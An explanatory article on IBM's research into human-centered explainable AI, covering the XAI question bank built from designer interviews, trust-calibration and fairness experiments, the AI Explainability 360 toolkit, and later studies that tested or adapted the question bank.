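# IBM Research on human-centered explainable AI: the XAI question bank and the trust calibration experiments

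## Explanations, trust and the IBM research group

Explainable AI (XAI) is the study of methods and designs that make an AI system's workings or outputs understandable to people. It began about four decades ago with expert systems, programs that reasoned from hand-written rules and could display the rules behind a conclusion. Interest revived in the 2010s, when machine-learning models, especially deep neural networks, became too complex for even specialists to follow. Human-centered explainable AI is the branch that starts from what the people receiving explanations want to know and what they do with the answers.

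In *Questioning the AI*, IBM researchers Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020) interviewed 20 design practitioners who worked on the company's AI products and compiled the XAI question bank, a list of questions that users may ask about an AI system. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), also at IBM, tested whether confidence scores and explanations help people judge when to rely on an AI's prediction.

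Both studies responded to the same problem. Machine-learning specialists had invented most explanation methods and had mostly judged them by their own sense of what a good explanation is. Liao and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts flu and lists sneezing and headache as the symptoms that contributed to the prediction, which may be of little use to a doctor. Free software gave any product team access to dozens of explanation methods, but the published advice on choosing among them was written for data scientists and used criteria such as whether the explanation comes before or after the model's training. There was little evidence from users. Explanations tended to improve people's understanding of a system, but studies had conflicting results on whether they affected trust or acceptance.

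### One prediction, explained several ways

In the task that Zhang and colleagues used, for example, a model predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year from eight attributes in 1994 US census data: age, sex, race, marital status, years of education, class of employer, occupation and weekly hours. One person in the data is a married 50-year-old white man who works 40 hours a week as a manager in the private sector.

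A global explanation describes how the model works overall. For this model, it might be a ranking of the eight attributes by importance, with marital status at the top, or a small decision tree that roughly reproduces the model's behavior. It is the same for every person the model assesses.

A local explanation is an account of why the model made one particular prediction. The commonest form is feature attribution, which shows how much each input feature pushed the prediction up or down. The IBM researchers computed theirs with the Shapley method, which starts from a base value for an average person and adds a positive or negative contribution for each attribute:

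score = base + contribution of age + contribution of marital status + … + contribution of weekly hours

A positive score means a prediction above $50,000. With invented numbers, the base might be −1.5, since most people in the data earn less than $50,000, and the manager's contributions might be +1.0 for marriage, +0.8 for occupation, +0.3 for age, −0.4 for education and zero for the rest. The total is just above zero, at +0.2, so the model predicts that he earns more than $50,000.

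A counterfactual explanation describes what would have to change for the model to give a different prediction. For the same man, the explanation might be that the model would have predicted an income below $50,000 if he had not been a manager. Someone checking the prediction may want to see every contribution, while someone unhappy with it will probably want to know what would have changed it.

A confidence score is the model's estimate of the probability that a given prediction is correct, and it doesn't include the reasons for the prediction. With two possible outcomes, it ranges from 50% to 100%. If the scores above are log-odds, a common scale for such models, a total of 0.2 converts to 1/(1 + e^−0.2), or about 55%.

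### Calibrated confidence and calibrated trust

Confidence scores are useful only if they are accurate. A model's confidence is calibrated if predictions given 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time, and likewise at every other level. A developer can check this by collecting all the predictions with a given score and counting how many were correct. Many classifiers fail this check, but Zhang and colleagues found a close match between confidence and accuracy in their own models.

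A user's trust is calibrated if they rely on the AI more when it is likely to be right and less when it is likely to be wrong. Even a perfectly calibrated confidence score doesn't guarantee this, because people can ignore or misread it. People can also calibrate their trust without seeing a score, if experience has taught them the model's error boundary, the line between the cases it tends to get right and those it tends to get wrong.

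Trust calibration also differs from raising trust, the aim of much earlier work. Suppose a user accepts half of an AI's recommendations, then accepts nine in ten after reading that the system is highly accurate. The user's trust has risen, but if the newly accepted recommendations include good and bad ones in the same proportion as before, the user is no better at telling them apart. This hardly matters when the AI far outperforms the user, because accepting more of its recommendations improves the results anyway. It matters a good deal when the two are about equally good, and Zhang and colleagues point out that raising trust in an inferior model is deceptive.

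There was an argument that local explanations should help with calibration. When a model is unsure, perhaps no single attribute contributes strongly, so the explanation looks inconclusive and the user becomes cautious. Zhang and colleagues knew of no experiment that had tested this in AI-assisted decision making. The invented example above suggests one way the explanation could fail to make the user cautious. The manager's score is close to zero, but marriage and occupation both made large contributions, which the base value almost cancelled. A user who looked only at the longest bars could feel quite sure of the prediction.

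### Explanations as answers to questions

The question bank rests on the idea that an explanation is an answer to a question, so the way to find out what explanations people need is to find out what they ask. Liao and colleagues took the idea partly from Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a review that drew on more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. (Its author is Tim Miller, then at the University of Melbourne; the co-author of the question bank is Sarah Miller of IBM.)

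Miller defines an explanation as an answer to a why-question and argues that why-questions are contrastive. People ask why P happened rather than Q, even when they leave Q unspoken. In the review's example, an entomologist asks why a program labeled an image as a spider instead of a beetle. The answer is that the animal has eight legs and beetles have six. It can leave out the number of eyes and the lack of wings, though these may also have contributed to the label. *Explainable AI* (2017), a shorter companion paper, adds that a contrastive question is often easier to answer than a request for a full causal account, because the explainer needs to know only the difference between the two cases.

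The review has three other main findings. People select one or two causes from the many available, with predictable biases. They explain things to each other as part of a conversation, fitting the explanation to what they think the listener already believes. Statistics make poor explanations unless a cause comes with them. On this view, telling the manager that most people like him earn over $50,000 would not explain much. It might still help someone decide whether to accept the prediction, which is a separate problem that confidence scores address.

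Users ask more than why-questions, however. The closest model for the question bank was a set of "intelligibility types" that Brian Lim and Anind Dey had developed for context-aware applications, programs that adapt to circumstances such as the user's location or activity. Lim and Dey gave crowdworkers scenarios involving such programs and sorted the questions the workers asked into types. These covered a program's inputs and outputs, its logic (why, why not, how, what if and what else), certainty and control. They then built a toolkit that generated explanations by type.

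Liao and colleagues found that how, why, why not and what if questions applied directly to machine learning, and they built the bank's nine categories around them. They also included questions about a model's training data, output and performance, which fall outside Miller's definition of an explanation. The answer to "how often is it wrong?" doesn't identify a cause, but a user deciding whether to rely on the manager's predicted income might well want to know it first.

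### The researchers and AI Explainability 360

Q. Vera Liao, a specialist in human-computer interaction, worked on both 2020 studies. Daniel Gruen and Sarah Miller, at IBM Research in Cambridge, Massachusetts, co-authored the question bank with her. Yunfeng Zhang and Rachel Bellamy worked with Liao on the trust experiments at IBM's laboratory in Yorktown Heights, New York. Bellamy, a cognitive psychologist by training, had led a team of interaction researchers and designers there, according to a profile on the conference site Researchr.

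Liao had moved to Microsoft Research by 2022. The University of Michigan's *CSE welcomes six new faculty* announced Liao's arrival as an associate professor of computer science in 2025, and the university profile page *Q. Vera Liao*, from MIDAS, still listed Liao in that post in July 2026. Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute's *Daniel M. Gruen* lists Gruen as research staff on projects there, including a health-research center run jointly with IBM. The profiles that Bellamy and Zhang registered on Researchr in 2020 list both at IBM.

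Liao, Zhang and Bellamy were also among the 20 people who created AI Explainability 360, a free software toolkit that IBM released in August 2019. *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (Arya, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019) describes its first version, which contained eight explanation methods, two metrics for evaluating explanations, and a decision tree for choosing a method. The paper illustrates the choice with a bank that uses a model to assess loans. A loan officer who wants to check an approval gets examples of similar applicants whom the bank also approved. A rejected applicant learns which factors would need to change for approval. An executive who cares about the model's general soundness gets a simpler model that approximates the full one.

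In that illustration, the users pick their own explanations. Arya and colleagues concede that a data scientist would more commonly choose for them. The data scientist would then need to know what a loan officer wants to ask, and the question bank was an attempt to supply that knowledge.

A later account of the toolkit shows questions doing this work in practice. Arya, Bellamy and colleagues (2021), in *AI Explainability 360*, tell of a financial institution whose data scientists set out to answer four questions about each of their models:

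- Which features generally matter most to the model's decisions?
- Which features drove the decision for a certain input?
- Which features could change minimally and alter the decision?
- Do similar inputs produce the same decision?

The toolkit had grown to ten methods by then, with at least one for each. But the toolkit had inspired some of the questions, so the fit is weak evidence that it met needs people already had.

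The same paper reports 26,218 downloads by September 2021, which indicates programmers' interest but not whether anyone understood the explanations. In one of its case studies, an IT division had a model that sorted customer complaints with close to 95% accuracy, but staff distrusted it because nobody could explain its errors. Experts there judged about 80% of the toolkit's explanations of misclassified complaints reasonable, compared with 40% under an earlier approach, and felt that this helped to develop trust in the system. More trust may be appropriate for a model with so few errors, but the paper does not report whether staff became better at spotting the complaints it got wrong.

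### The 2019 fairness experiment

Liao, Zhang and Bellamy had already run an experiment on whether explanations help people notice a model's faults, in that case racial bias. For *Explaining Models*, Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019) recruited 160 US workers in September 2018 on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. The workers judged a model that predicted whether criminal defendants would re-offend. The model's data came from Broward County, Florida, and had a known racial bias.

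The researchers trained two versions of the model. In the version trained on the raw data, being African American had a weight of 0.177 toward a prediction of re-offending. For the other version, they first processed the data to reduce bias, which lowered the weight to −0.036, where zero would mean no effect. The two versions had similar accuracy (67.1% and 67.6%). The raw version was thus unfair as a whole, and it was also unfair to 23 individual defendants in the test data, for whom changing race alone would have reversed the prediction. These were all borderline cases, with an average confidence of 52%.

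Each worker saw one version of the model and one of four styles of explanation.

| Style | Scope | What the worker saw |
|---|---|---|
| Input influence | Global | Plus or minus signs showing the weight of each feature |
| Demographic | Global | For each feature, the share of similar people in the training data who had the predicted outcome |
| Sensitivity | Local | Changes to this defendant's features that would reverse the prediction |
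| Case-based | Local | The share of people with identical features who had the predicted outcome |

Each worker judged six defendants, two of them from the cases in which race was decisive. For each defendant, workers made their own prediction and then saw the model's prediction with its explanation. They then rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that the software had made the prediction fairly.

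Participants rated the raw version significantly less fair than the processed one, and the cases in which race was decisive significantly less fair than the others. The gap between the two groups of cases depended on the style of explanation and was wider with local explanations. Dodge and colleagues conclude that local explanations are better at exposing unfairness in particular cases. The support for this is modest, because only one of the comparisons they report between a local and a global style, sensitivity against input influence, reached the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.02). Sensitivity against demographic and case-based against input influence both had p = 0.07.

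The original claim concerned differences between cases, although Zhang and colleagues later summarized it roughly as a finding that local explanations are better at exposing an unfair model. The researchers had expected sensitivity explanations to stand out most on the raw version, but they found no sign of this in their first analysis (p = 0.66). The effect appeared (p = 0.03) only when they accounted for the workers' prior opinions. Being told that a different race would have changed the prediction lowered ratings from workers who already thought it unfair to use race, but not from the roughly one third who considered race a fair or neutral factor. The researchers found this effect by trying several combinations of factors, so it deserves less weight than a result predicted in advance.

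Fairness ratings also reflect factors other than the model's unfairness. Workers tended to rate predictions with case-based explanations lowest, and their comments suggest why. One objected that the software had compared the defendant with only 22 people with identical features, little more than half of whom had re-offended. For 16% of the test data, fewer than half of the people with identical features had the predicted outcome, so the explanation contradicted the prediction it was meant to support. A low rating in such a case may have been a reasonable judgment of the explanation, and it is weak evidence that the worker had detected bias in the model.

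The participants were crowdworkers, not judges. Dodge and colleagues left out confidence scores because they could not control for them. The 2020 trust experiments focused on those scores, and participants had to tell a single model's good predictions from its bad ones.

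## Interviews with product designers: how the question bank was made

Liao, Gruen and Miller expected product teams to have no established way to find out what users wanted explained, and no shared technical vocabulary for discussing it. A list of plain questions would let designers talk about explanations without discussing the algorithms. The researchers made the list by writing down the questions that each existing explanation method could answer. They could then use the interviews to find user questions that the methods didn't answer.

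### From methods to questions

Liao and colleagues started with a taxonomy of methods for explaining an opaque model after training. They sorted the methods by the form of explanation a user would see, whereas most taxonomies used criteria that matter to data scientists, such as the model's complexity or whether a method works with any model. In Liao's taxonomy, a set of rules and a decision tree counted as different methods, but two algorithms that both produced feature attributions counted as one. Liao and colleagues took three groups from *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (Guidotti et al., 2018): methods that explain the whole model, methods that explain one prediction, and methods for inspecting how the prediction changes with the input. They added a fourth group, explanation by example, and ended up with nine methods in all.

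Next they matched the methods to questions. Alongside how, why, why not and what if, the four types borrowed from Lim and Dey, they found two kinds of question that existing methods could answer but the earlier list lacked. "How to be that" questions concern the changes, usually the smallest ones, that would produce a different prediction. "How to still be this" questions concern the changes, usually the largest ones, that would leave the prediction as it is. Four other specialists reviewed the resulting table. Three of its rows show the pattern:

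| Method | What the user sees | Questions it can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree approximation | A simple tree that roughly reproduces the model | How; sometimes why, why not and what if |
| Feature attribution | The contribution of each feature to this prediction | Why |
| Contrastive or counterfactual features | The features that would change the prediction if they were altered, absent or present | Why, why not, how to be that |

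The tree gets a "sometimes" because it only approximates the model and may not hold for the case the user is asking about.

The remaining three categories, input (the training data), output and performance, cover descriptive facts rather than the model's reasoning. Liao and colleagues gave each of the nine categories a leading question and two or three further examples.

The table below pairs one question from each category with an invented version about the income model and the 50-year-old manager. An "instance" is a single case. The table quotes the bank's questions from *Information That Matters* (2024), a study of people affected by algorithmic decisions, which reprints them in full.

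| Category | Question in the bank | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Input | What kind of data does the system learn from? | Which year's census did it learn from? |
| Output | What does the system output mean? | Does "above $50,000" include investment income? |
| Performance | How often does the system make mistakes? | How many people in a hundred does it get wrong? |
| How | What is the system's overall logic? | How does it weigh marriage against education? |
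| Why | Why is this instance given this prediction? | Why does it put this man above $50,000? |
| Why not | Why is this instance predicted P instead of Q? | Why above $50,000 and not below? |
| What if | What would the system predict if this instance changes to…? | What if he worked 20 hours a week? |
| How to be that | How should this instance change to get a different prediction? | What would put him below $50,000? |
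| How to still be this | What is the scope of change permitted to still get the same prediction? | How far could his hours fall before the prediction changed? |

### The interviews

The researchers recruited 20 people through IBM's internal chat groups, looking for staff who had worked on the design of an AI product and knew its users well. Most were designers or user researchers, but a data scientist and a project manager also took part. Five worked on decision support for businesses and five on medical tools. The others worked on products such as a customer-care chatbot and tools for training models, or led design teams across several products.

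In a later talk, Liao said there were 16 products. Eleven had some general description of the data or algorithm, and only six explained individual decisions. Many designers were therefore discussing kinds of explanation their users had never seen.

Each interview took 45 to 60 minutes by video call. The designer picked a product whose users, in the designer's view, needed to understand the AI, then described it and listed as many user questions as possible. The researchers showed the question bank only after this, as a set of cards on a shared screen. After a pilot, they had combined why and why not on one card, and what if and the two "how to" categories on another, leaving six cards and a blank. For each card, the designer said whether users had asked such questions and, if they hadn't, whether they might. If time allowed, the designer also sorted the cards by priority. With the three team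 leads, the researchers mostly discussed the general state of explainability in their products.

The interviews produced about 1,000 minutes of recordings, from which the researchers extracted 607 passages on explainability. One researcher coded the passages, discussing them frequently with the others. They found 170 user questions, of which 124 fitted the nine categories and 46 did not.

They discarded 22 of the 46 because the questions did not generalize to other AI products. One example was "what is the summary of the article?" They grouped the remaining 24 by intent, which yielded five questions for a set called "others":

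- How or why will the system change over time?
- How can the system be improved?
- Why does it use, or not use, a particular feature, rule or type of data?
- What does a technical term mean?
- What results have other people had with the system?

The 124 questions that did fit also changed the bank. For instance, the original input card had a question about the source of the data but none about the sample size, so the researchers added one. The original list had three or four questions per category, for a total of 27 to 36. Sipos, Schäfer and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Explanation Needs of End-users*, count 49 in the published version, so the interviews supplied between 13 and 22.

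Other papers give different counts. Shen and Huang (2021), in *Explaining the Road Not Taken*, list 43 questions because they leave out six of the more detailed "how" questions. Liao and Varshney (2021), in *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)*, put the total at more than 50. The exact number matters little, since some of the questions overlap. When Sipos and colleagues used the bank to classify what users said, "How does the system make predictions?" and "What is the system's overall logic?" often matched the same statements.

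By these figures, the nine categories covered 73% of the user questions, or 84% excluding the discarded ones. Both percentages may be too high, because the 170 questions came from the whole interview, including the part after the designers had seen the cards.

### Why users want explanations

According to the designers, users mostly wanted explanations so they could act on them. One designer worked on a supply-chain tool that predicted late deliveries. If the cause was the weather, the user could do nothing, but a smaller problem might need only a quick phone call. The user could not tell which it was from the prediction alone.

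Users also wanted to judge a system's capabilities, both when deciding whether to adopt it and later, when watching for its weaknesses. A designer of a medical imaging system spoke of a "calibration of trust" and of telling users about known ways the system failed. Liao and colleagues note that product teams were usually more worried about users trusting the AI too little than too much.

Some users wanted to adapt to the system. For example, clinicians whose notes an AI processed wanted to know how it extracted information so they could write notes it would handle better. In other products, users could correct the AI or its data, and explanations showed them what to correct. A few designers also felt an ethical responsibility to explain, whatever the user's purpose.

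These purposes did not always require explaining the model's reasoning. A designer of a clinical tool said that doctors disliked explanations that amounted to "this is how I do it, take it or leave it." The team had more success when the tool imitated how doctors look for evidence. It presented a published paper, showed that the paper matched the patient, and pointed to the statements for or against a treatment.

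### The questions designers ranked high and low

Designers often ranked the card for "why" and "why not" at or near the top, and they reported that users of every product asked such questions. Users usually asked them after a surprising result. A user who asks "why?" then probably means "why not what I expected?", as Tim Miller's account of contrastive explanation would predict.

The available methods were much better at answering "why" questions. One designer, who worked on a sales-inventory tool, had tried LIME, a popular algorithm that produces feature attributions. LIME would show that an item was not going to sell because it was boot cut, but the designer also wanted to know whether a skinny cut would have done better, which the attribution could not show. Another designer, who worked with text, found that highlighting the keywords behind a prediction did not explain an error.

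Part of the difficulty is that the software often has no record of what the user expected. The alternative is obvious when there are only two possible outcomes, as in the income model. But if a model chooses among hundreds of labels, the user would have to name the label they expected, so Liao and colleagues favored interactive explanations that allow follow-up questions.

The gap also existed outside IBM. Shen and Huang compared the bank with 218 papers on explaining language-processing models, published between 2015 and 2020. About 44% of the explanations in those papers were feature attributions. Only three papers focused on counterfactual explanations, the form that could answer "why P instead of Q?" Shen and Huang matched forms of explanation to questions by judgment, so the percentages are rough, but the imbalance is too large for that to change the conclusion.

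The categories "what if", "how to be that" and "how to still be this" ranked low, and the designers could recall only three user questions about them. The bank still includes ten questions from these categories, out of 49 in total, because methods existed to answer them. Liao and colleagues argue that few commercial products offered such explanations and that people may start asking for them once they know about them. Several designers liked the idea when it came up in the interview. One imagined supply-chain managers adjusting a recommendation and watching the effect on cost. This is a reasonable argument for trying these explanations, but weak evidence that users already wanted them.

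Performance repeatedly ranked last, which surprised the researchers. It ranked especially low where users had no background in AI or the decisions were less critical. Designers were reluctant to display accuracy figures because they thought lay users would struggle to interpret them, and because the figures might not match the accuracy those users saw on their own data. One designer said a small improvement in accuracy would change nothing, because users would still have to check the output.

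The designers were just as skeptical about confidence scores and repeatedly dismissed them as giving users too little to act on. One pointed out that people signal doubt through their choice of words rather than percentages, and called a score of 67% a "stupid and hard to use metric." Another said users couldn't tell from a score whether the system would do what they wanted or whether they could trust it.

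The designers still wanted to tell users what kinds of mistakes to expect, which suggests that users cared about errors. Doctors looking for tumors, for example, will accept many false alarms to avoid missing a tumor, and a developer who tunes a system that way should say so. The complaint about confidence scores was also about how they feel to use. A score that people find awkward could still improve their decisions. The designers had not measured that, but Zhang and colleagues did in their experiments.

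Interest in the other categories depended on the situation. Users asked about training data when they were first getting to know a system or could change the data themselves. Questions about output mostly concerned how to use it. People responsible for quality control and people with technical backgrounds were the most likely to ask how the whole model worked, while a phrase like "keyword matching" might be enough for others.

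Liao and colleagues traced this variation to five factors: the user's motive, the stage of use, the type of algorithm or data, the nature of the decision, and the user's knowledge and role. A product team therefore can't choose the right explanation by job title alone, as AI Explainability 360's example of the loan officer, applicant and executive might suggest. Liao and Varshney describe a doctor who wants an overview when first introduced to a risk-prediction system and later wants the reasons for a particular patient's score.

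### Obstacles in product teams

Even when designers knew what to explain, other goals conflicted with explaining it. Doctors did not want their workflow interrupted, and any added explanation risked doing that. Some products relied on proprietary data, and exposing an algorithm could create legal or marketing problems. An explanation could also put users off by revealing a rationale they considered wrong, outdated or too simple. One designer described a product as a "victim of trying to be too transparent."

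Designers also depended on data scientists to implement explanations, and teams facing a release date were often unwilling to spend the time. Many designers did not know enough about the methods to argue for a particular one. One participant, whom Liao quoted in the later talk, described everybody as "feeling their way in the dark with no lights." The designers asked for guidance on what to explain and for examples of finished designs. Liao and colleagues suggested using the bank to work out what to explain, and the table linking methods to questions to find possible ways to explain it. *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences* (Liao, Pribić and colleagues, 2021) turned this into a four-step procedure.

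### How far the evidence goes

The interviews are good evidence about the designers' work, including their disputes with data scientists, trouble with the available tools, and reluctance to show certain numbers. They are weaker evidence about users, because the researchers learned users' questions from what the designers remembered. Liao and colleagues write that because they spoke to designers instead of end users, "we cannot claim this is a complete analysis of user needs." They also acknowledge that everyone they interviewed worked for one company, that the products mostly supported high-stakes tasks, where the need for explanations may be greater, and that demand could change as new methods became available.

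The researchers asked each designer to pick a product whose users needed to understand the AI, so the interviews can't be used to estimate how common that need is. The priority rankings are even weaker evidence because designers sorted the cards only when there was time.

Later descriptions of the bank tend to omit these qualifications. Liao and Varshney call its contents "common questions users ask," and Shen and Huang credit it with an in-depth analysis of lay users' needs. Liao, Pribić and colleagues more accurately describe the questions as "crowdsourced" from designers.

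The study also did not test any answers to the questions. Designers could report that users often asked why, but the study did not give users explanations and measure whether their decisions got better or worse. Liao and colleagues called the bank a starting point and invited others to extend it by asking end users directly. Researchers who did so found gaps. Sipos and colleagues observed art historians who had questions about the interface that were not in the bank. In *Patient-Centred Explainability in IVF Outcome Prediction*, Sivaprasad (2025) found that users of a fertility-prediction tool asked mainly about its design and features.

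## The question bank in use: design projects and studies of users

The designers IBM interviewed had reported their users' questions from memory. In the design process Liao and colleagues published in 2021, a product team asks the users themselves and uses the bank mainly to sort what they say. The researchers developed the process in workshops with 11 volunteers from one technology company, took comments from 10 more people, and tried it on two projects, a system to warn a hospital's staff about high-risk patients and a crime-analysis tool. The crime-analysis team had completed only the first half of the process by publication.

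The process has four steps:

1. Designers ask users what questions the AI must answer to be useful and trustworthy, why they would ask each one, and what a good answer would look like.
2. The team sorts the questions into categories, picks the ones to answer first, and turns the users' reasons into a list of requirements for the design.
3. Designers and AI engineers choose a technique for each of those categories.
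4. They build a prototype, check it against the requirements, and revise the design and the techniques together.

For the third step, Liao and colleagues supply a mapping guide that expands the 2020 table of methods and questions. A designer looks up a question category and finds descriptions of possible explanations, the algorithms that produce them, and links to free code. Under "why not", for example, the options are to describe the changes that would have led to the expected prediction or to show typical cases with that outcome. For questions about data and output, the guide recommends written documentation instead of an algorithm. A data scientist who commented on the process said that all "everyone talks about is LIME and SHAP", two popular feature-attribution methods, so a longer list of methods had some value in itself.

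### The hospital project

In 2020 a team at IBM was working with a large hospital on a neural network that predicted patients' risk of adverse events, such as an unplanned hospital stay. The team had trained it mainly on Medicare claims. They interviewed nine doctors and research nurses, four from IBM and five from the hospital.

The clinicians first described how they judged a patient's risk and imagined how an AI might help. The interviewers then asked what they would want to know about the AI, and collected 54 questions, between 3 and 12 per person. The clinician who asked 12 had long experience with AI systems, and Liao and colleagues observed that such experience affected the number and range of questions.

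The team gave priority to the four categories with the most questions:

| Category | Clinicians who asked (of 9) | Example, some shortened | What the prototype showed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why | 9 | What are the main risk factors for this person? | The patient's features, ranked by their effect on the predicted risk |
| How to be that | 6 | What can I adjust in this patient's care? | Risk factors to eliminate, with links to resources |
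| Data | 5 | What medical conditions do patients in the training data have? | The source, size, demographics and gaps of the data |
| Performance | 4 | On which patients might it work worse? | The model's confidence, in words and as an error bar |

Two of these categories, "how to be that" and performance, had ranked low with the designers in the earlier interviews. The clinicians' questions suggest why the designers might have missed them. Four clinicians wanted to know where the system was likely to fail and six wanted to know how to lower a patient's risk, but none asked for an accuracy figure or for a counterfactual explanation by name. With nine participants, the counts are only suggestive, and the interviewers had prompted for anything the clinicians needed to know "to trust or feel comfortable using it", which invites questions about performance.

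Sorting the questions also took judgment. One clinician asked what had worked for other patients with the same risk profile. The researchers classified this as a "how to be that" question, although it is at least as much about medicine as about the model.

### The contrastive method and its repair

The team chose the Contrastive Explanation Method to answer the "how to be that" questions. This algorithm looks for the features that would change the prediction most if they were higher, lower, absent or present, and estimates the effect of each. The first design listed the top features and how far the predicted risk would fall.

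The list included mood disorders and past visits to the emergency department, which a doctor can't undo. The algorithm didn't consider whether anyone could change a feature or how hard that would be, and the list gave no advice on how to make a change. One clinician had foreseen the problem in the interviews, saying that the suggestions had to be plausible: "I can't be like, calling everyone born in July."

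The team caught the fault before showing the design to clinicians, by checking the design against a requirement from the second step that the system should help users find the most actionable next steps. The engineers then constrained the algorithm to suggest only features that people can change. Data scientists and designers listed the features it suggested most often and worked with medical experts to link them to outside resources where they could. In the revised prototype, "pneumonia risk" came with information about the vaccine and a link to order it, and smoking came with programs for quitting.

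This made the suggestions usable, but a change that lowers the predicted risk won't necessarily lower the patient's actual risk, which is what the clinicians were asking about. If a model has learned that emergency visits are associated with later hospital stays, keeping a patient away from the emergency department would lower the predicted risk without making the patient healthier. The links to medical resources partly address this problem, because the case for vaccinating someone or helping them quit smoking doesn't depend on the model.

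The engineers settled on a substitute answer to the performance questions, too. They thought they could describe when the model was less reliable, but doubted that the descriptions would generalize, so they chose to show the model's confidence in each prediction. A clinician could then see that the model had low confidence in its prediction for one patient, but not that it tended to fail on patients with a certain condition.

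Designers later tested the system with the same clinicians, but Liao and colleagues left out the results of the last round and the final system because they were proprietary. The published account is good evidence that users' stated reasons can expose a bad design early, but it has no data on whether clinicians understood the predictions better or made better decisions. The team also included several explainability researchers, whose help most product teams lack.

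Liao and colleagues suggest using the bank as a checklist when a team can't interview many users. Users pick the questions that apply to them, or the team picks on their behalf. This works only if the bank covers what users want to know and people can tell which of its questions matter to them. Three studies give reasons to doubt both conditions.

### Questions about AI that writes code

The question bank was written with systems that make predictions or recommendations in mind. In *Investigating Explainability of Generative AI for Code through Scenario-based Design* (2022), Sun, Agarwal and colleagues, including Liao, studied models that produce something new, in this case computer code. They held nine online workshops with 43 people at a large technology company. They call the participants software engineers, though only 17 had that job title and the rest were mostly data scientists, researchers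 and software architects.

Each workshop dealt with one use: translating code between programming languages, completing unfinished code, or turning a plain-English request into code. Participants saw real output from a model and took the role of Alex, a fictional engineer whose team was about to start using the model. They wrote Alex's questions on virtual sticky notes, grouped them and voted for the most important. The researchers then sorted the questions into 11 categories.

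Input was the most common category, with about 16% of the questions. In the original bank, "input" means the training data. Here it meant what the user gives the model, and the questions included how specific a request should be and whether to break a problem into small pieces. Such questions hardly arise with the income model, which always takes the same eight attributes, but a code generator's output depends largely on how the request is worded.

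Three other categories were missing from the original nine. Users asked how they could control the model's behavior, what its limitations were, and what hardware or software it required. Input and control had both been among Lim and Dey's intelligibility types, so Sun and colleagues restored two categories that the bank had left out.

"Why" and "why not" questions ranked seventh, although the IBM designers had put them at or near the top. The stage of use probably explains much of the difference, since people introduced to a tool through a single example have had little chance to be surprised by it. Engineers who had used the tool for a month might well have asked about particular failures more often.

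In the second half of each workshop, Sun and colleagues showed sketches of four possible features, including a wavy underline for lines of code that the model had low confidence in. Participants thought it would direct their attention to code that needed checking, but they wanted more than the underline and asked for alternative versions of the line, a reason for the uncertainty, or a way to test that code on the spot. The IBM designers had made much the same complaint about confidence scores.

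### Watching art historians search for images

In spring 2022, Sipos and colleagues watched 12 art historians use imgs.ai, a tool that searches museum collections for similar images, on a task from the historians' own research. The participants thought aloud for about 25 minutes each, and the researchers didn't ask them for questions or encourage them to ask for explanations. Three of the researchers then matched each need the historians expressed to one of the bank's 49 questions, or marked it as new.

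They added 11 questions. Four concerned the output, such as which museum a recommended picture came from and why the tool displayed certain images before the user searched for anything. Two concerned the interface, for which they created a new category. Others concerned how a user-adjustable setting affects the results, whether the system learns from the user's activity, and who is responsible for the system.

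These may not all belong in a bank of questions about AI. The IBM researchers considered general usability guidelines relevant to explanation but left them out because the guidelines didn't help designers act on them. Sipos and colleagues reply that a need is real even if no one knows how to meet it. "What happens when I click this button?" applies to any software, and a list that includes every such question loses its focus. But some buttons in imgs.ai set how the model measures similarity between images, so asking what they do is also asking about the model.

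Sipos and colleagues spent much of their discussion time on overlap among the existing questions, and they found phrases such as "top rules" and "what kind" unclear. If three specialists needed several rounds of discussion to agree on what a question meant, a user working through the list as a checklist is unlikely to read the questions as intended. The researchers therefore wrote definitions for all 60 questions, but they had not yet tested the definitions on anyone else.

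### Offering the list to birdwatchers

Kim, Watkins and colleagues (2023) came closest to testing the bank as a checklist in *Help Me Help the AI*. They interviewed 20 users of Merlin, a phone app that identifies birds from photographs and sound recordings. The users ranged from people who knew nothing about AI to people who worked with it, and from beginning birders to ornithologists. Each interview included a survey with the bank's nine categories and a tenth, "transparency". For each question, participants marked whether they already knew the answer and whether they were curious to know more.

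For every question in the survey, most or all of the participants said they knew the answer or wanted to know it. Their interest fell when the interviewers asked how much effort they would make to find out. "I wouldn't go tremendously out of my way", one said, and nine others said much the same. Some would read documentation if it was easy to find. One preferred not to know how the app worked, so as not to "ruin the mystique". The main exceptions were three people who worked with AI and three with an unusually strong interest in birds.

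This is a serious problem for the checklist because ticking a box is easy, and a team that relied on the survey alone would have concluded that users wanted all ten categories. Kim and colleagues learned much more by asking about effort and actual use.

When discussing how they used the app, participants asked for practical help. Eight wanted to see the AI's confidence in its identification so they could decide when to believe it. One asked for a percentage. Another, who was not among the eight, would have been satisfied with a warning that the match might not be exact. These users' requests are evidence against the IBM designers' low opinion of confidence scores, but they don't show that the scores improve decisions.

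Two participants had already clipped recordings or removed the location to see how the app's answer changed. Users who can answer "what if" questions by experimenting in this way don't need to ask them, which may be one reason IBM's designers recalled so few such questions.

Participants also saw mock-up explanations of three identifications, two of which were wrong. Fourteen said they would use explanations to get better at identifying birds themselves, and seven said they would use them to decide when to trust the app. Kim and colleagues had no access to Merlin's models and had made up the explanations, so participants were describing how they expected to use a feature they had never used.

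### Versions for novices, chatbots and agents

Later researchers have adapted the bank for other people and systems. *Information That Matters* presents an "XAI Novice Question Bank" for people without AI expertise. The researchers interviewed people about two systems, one that predicts employment and one that monitors health. Participants had to decide whether to adopt each system, and they received spoken answers to their questions. The resulting catalog covers data and the system's context, use and specifications.

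*A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) presents a more technical version of the bank, organized around six components of the machine-learning workflow. Each question comes with a suggested method and the type of user it suits. The methods include counterfactuals and other familiar explanations, as well as fairness metrics and learning curves that show how a model's performance changes during training.

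Language models have changed how the bank is used more than what it contains. According to Sipos and colleagues, an earlier conversational system had extended the bank with many paraphrases of its questions. *SimXAI* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a small language model to interpret the user's question. It reduces the bank to 11 functions, one that retrieves a prediction and ten that provide explanations. The language model chooses a function, runs it, and puts the result into words.

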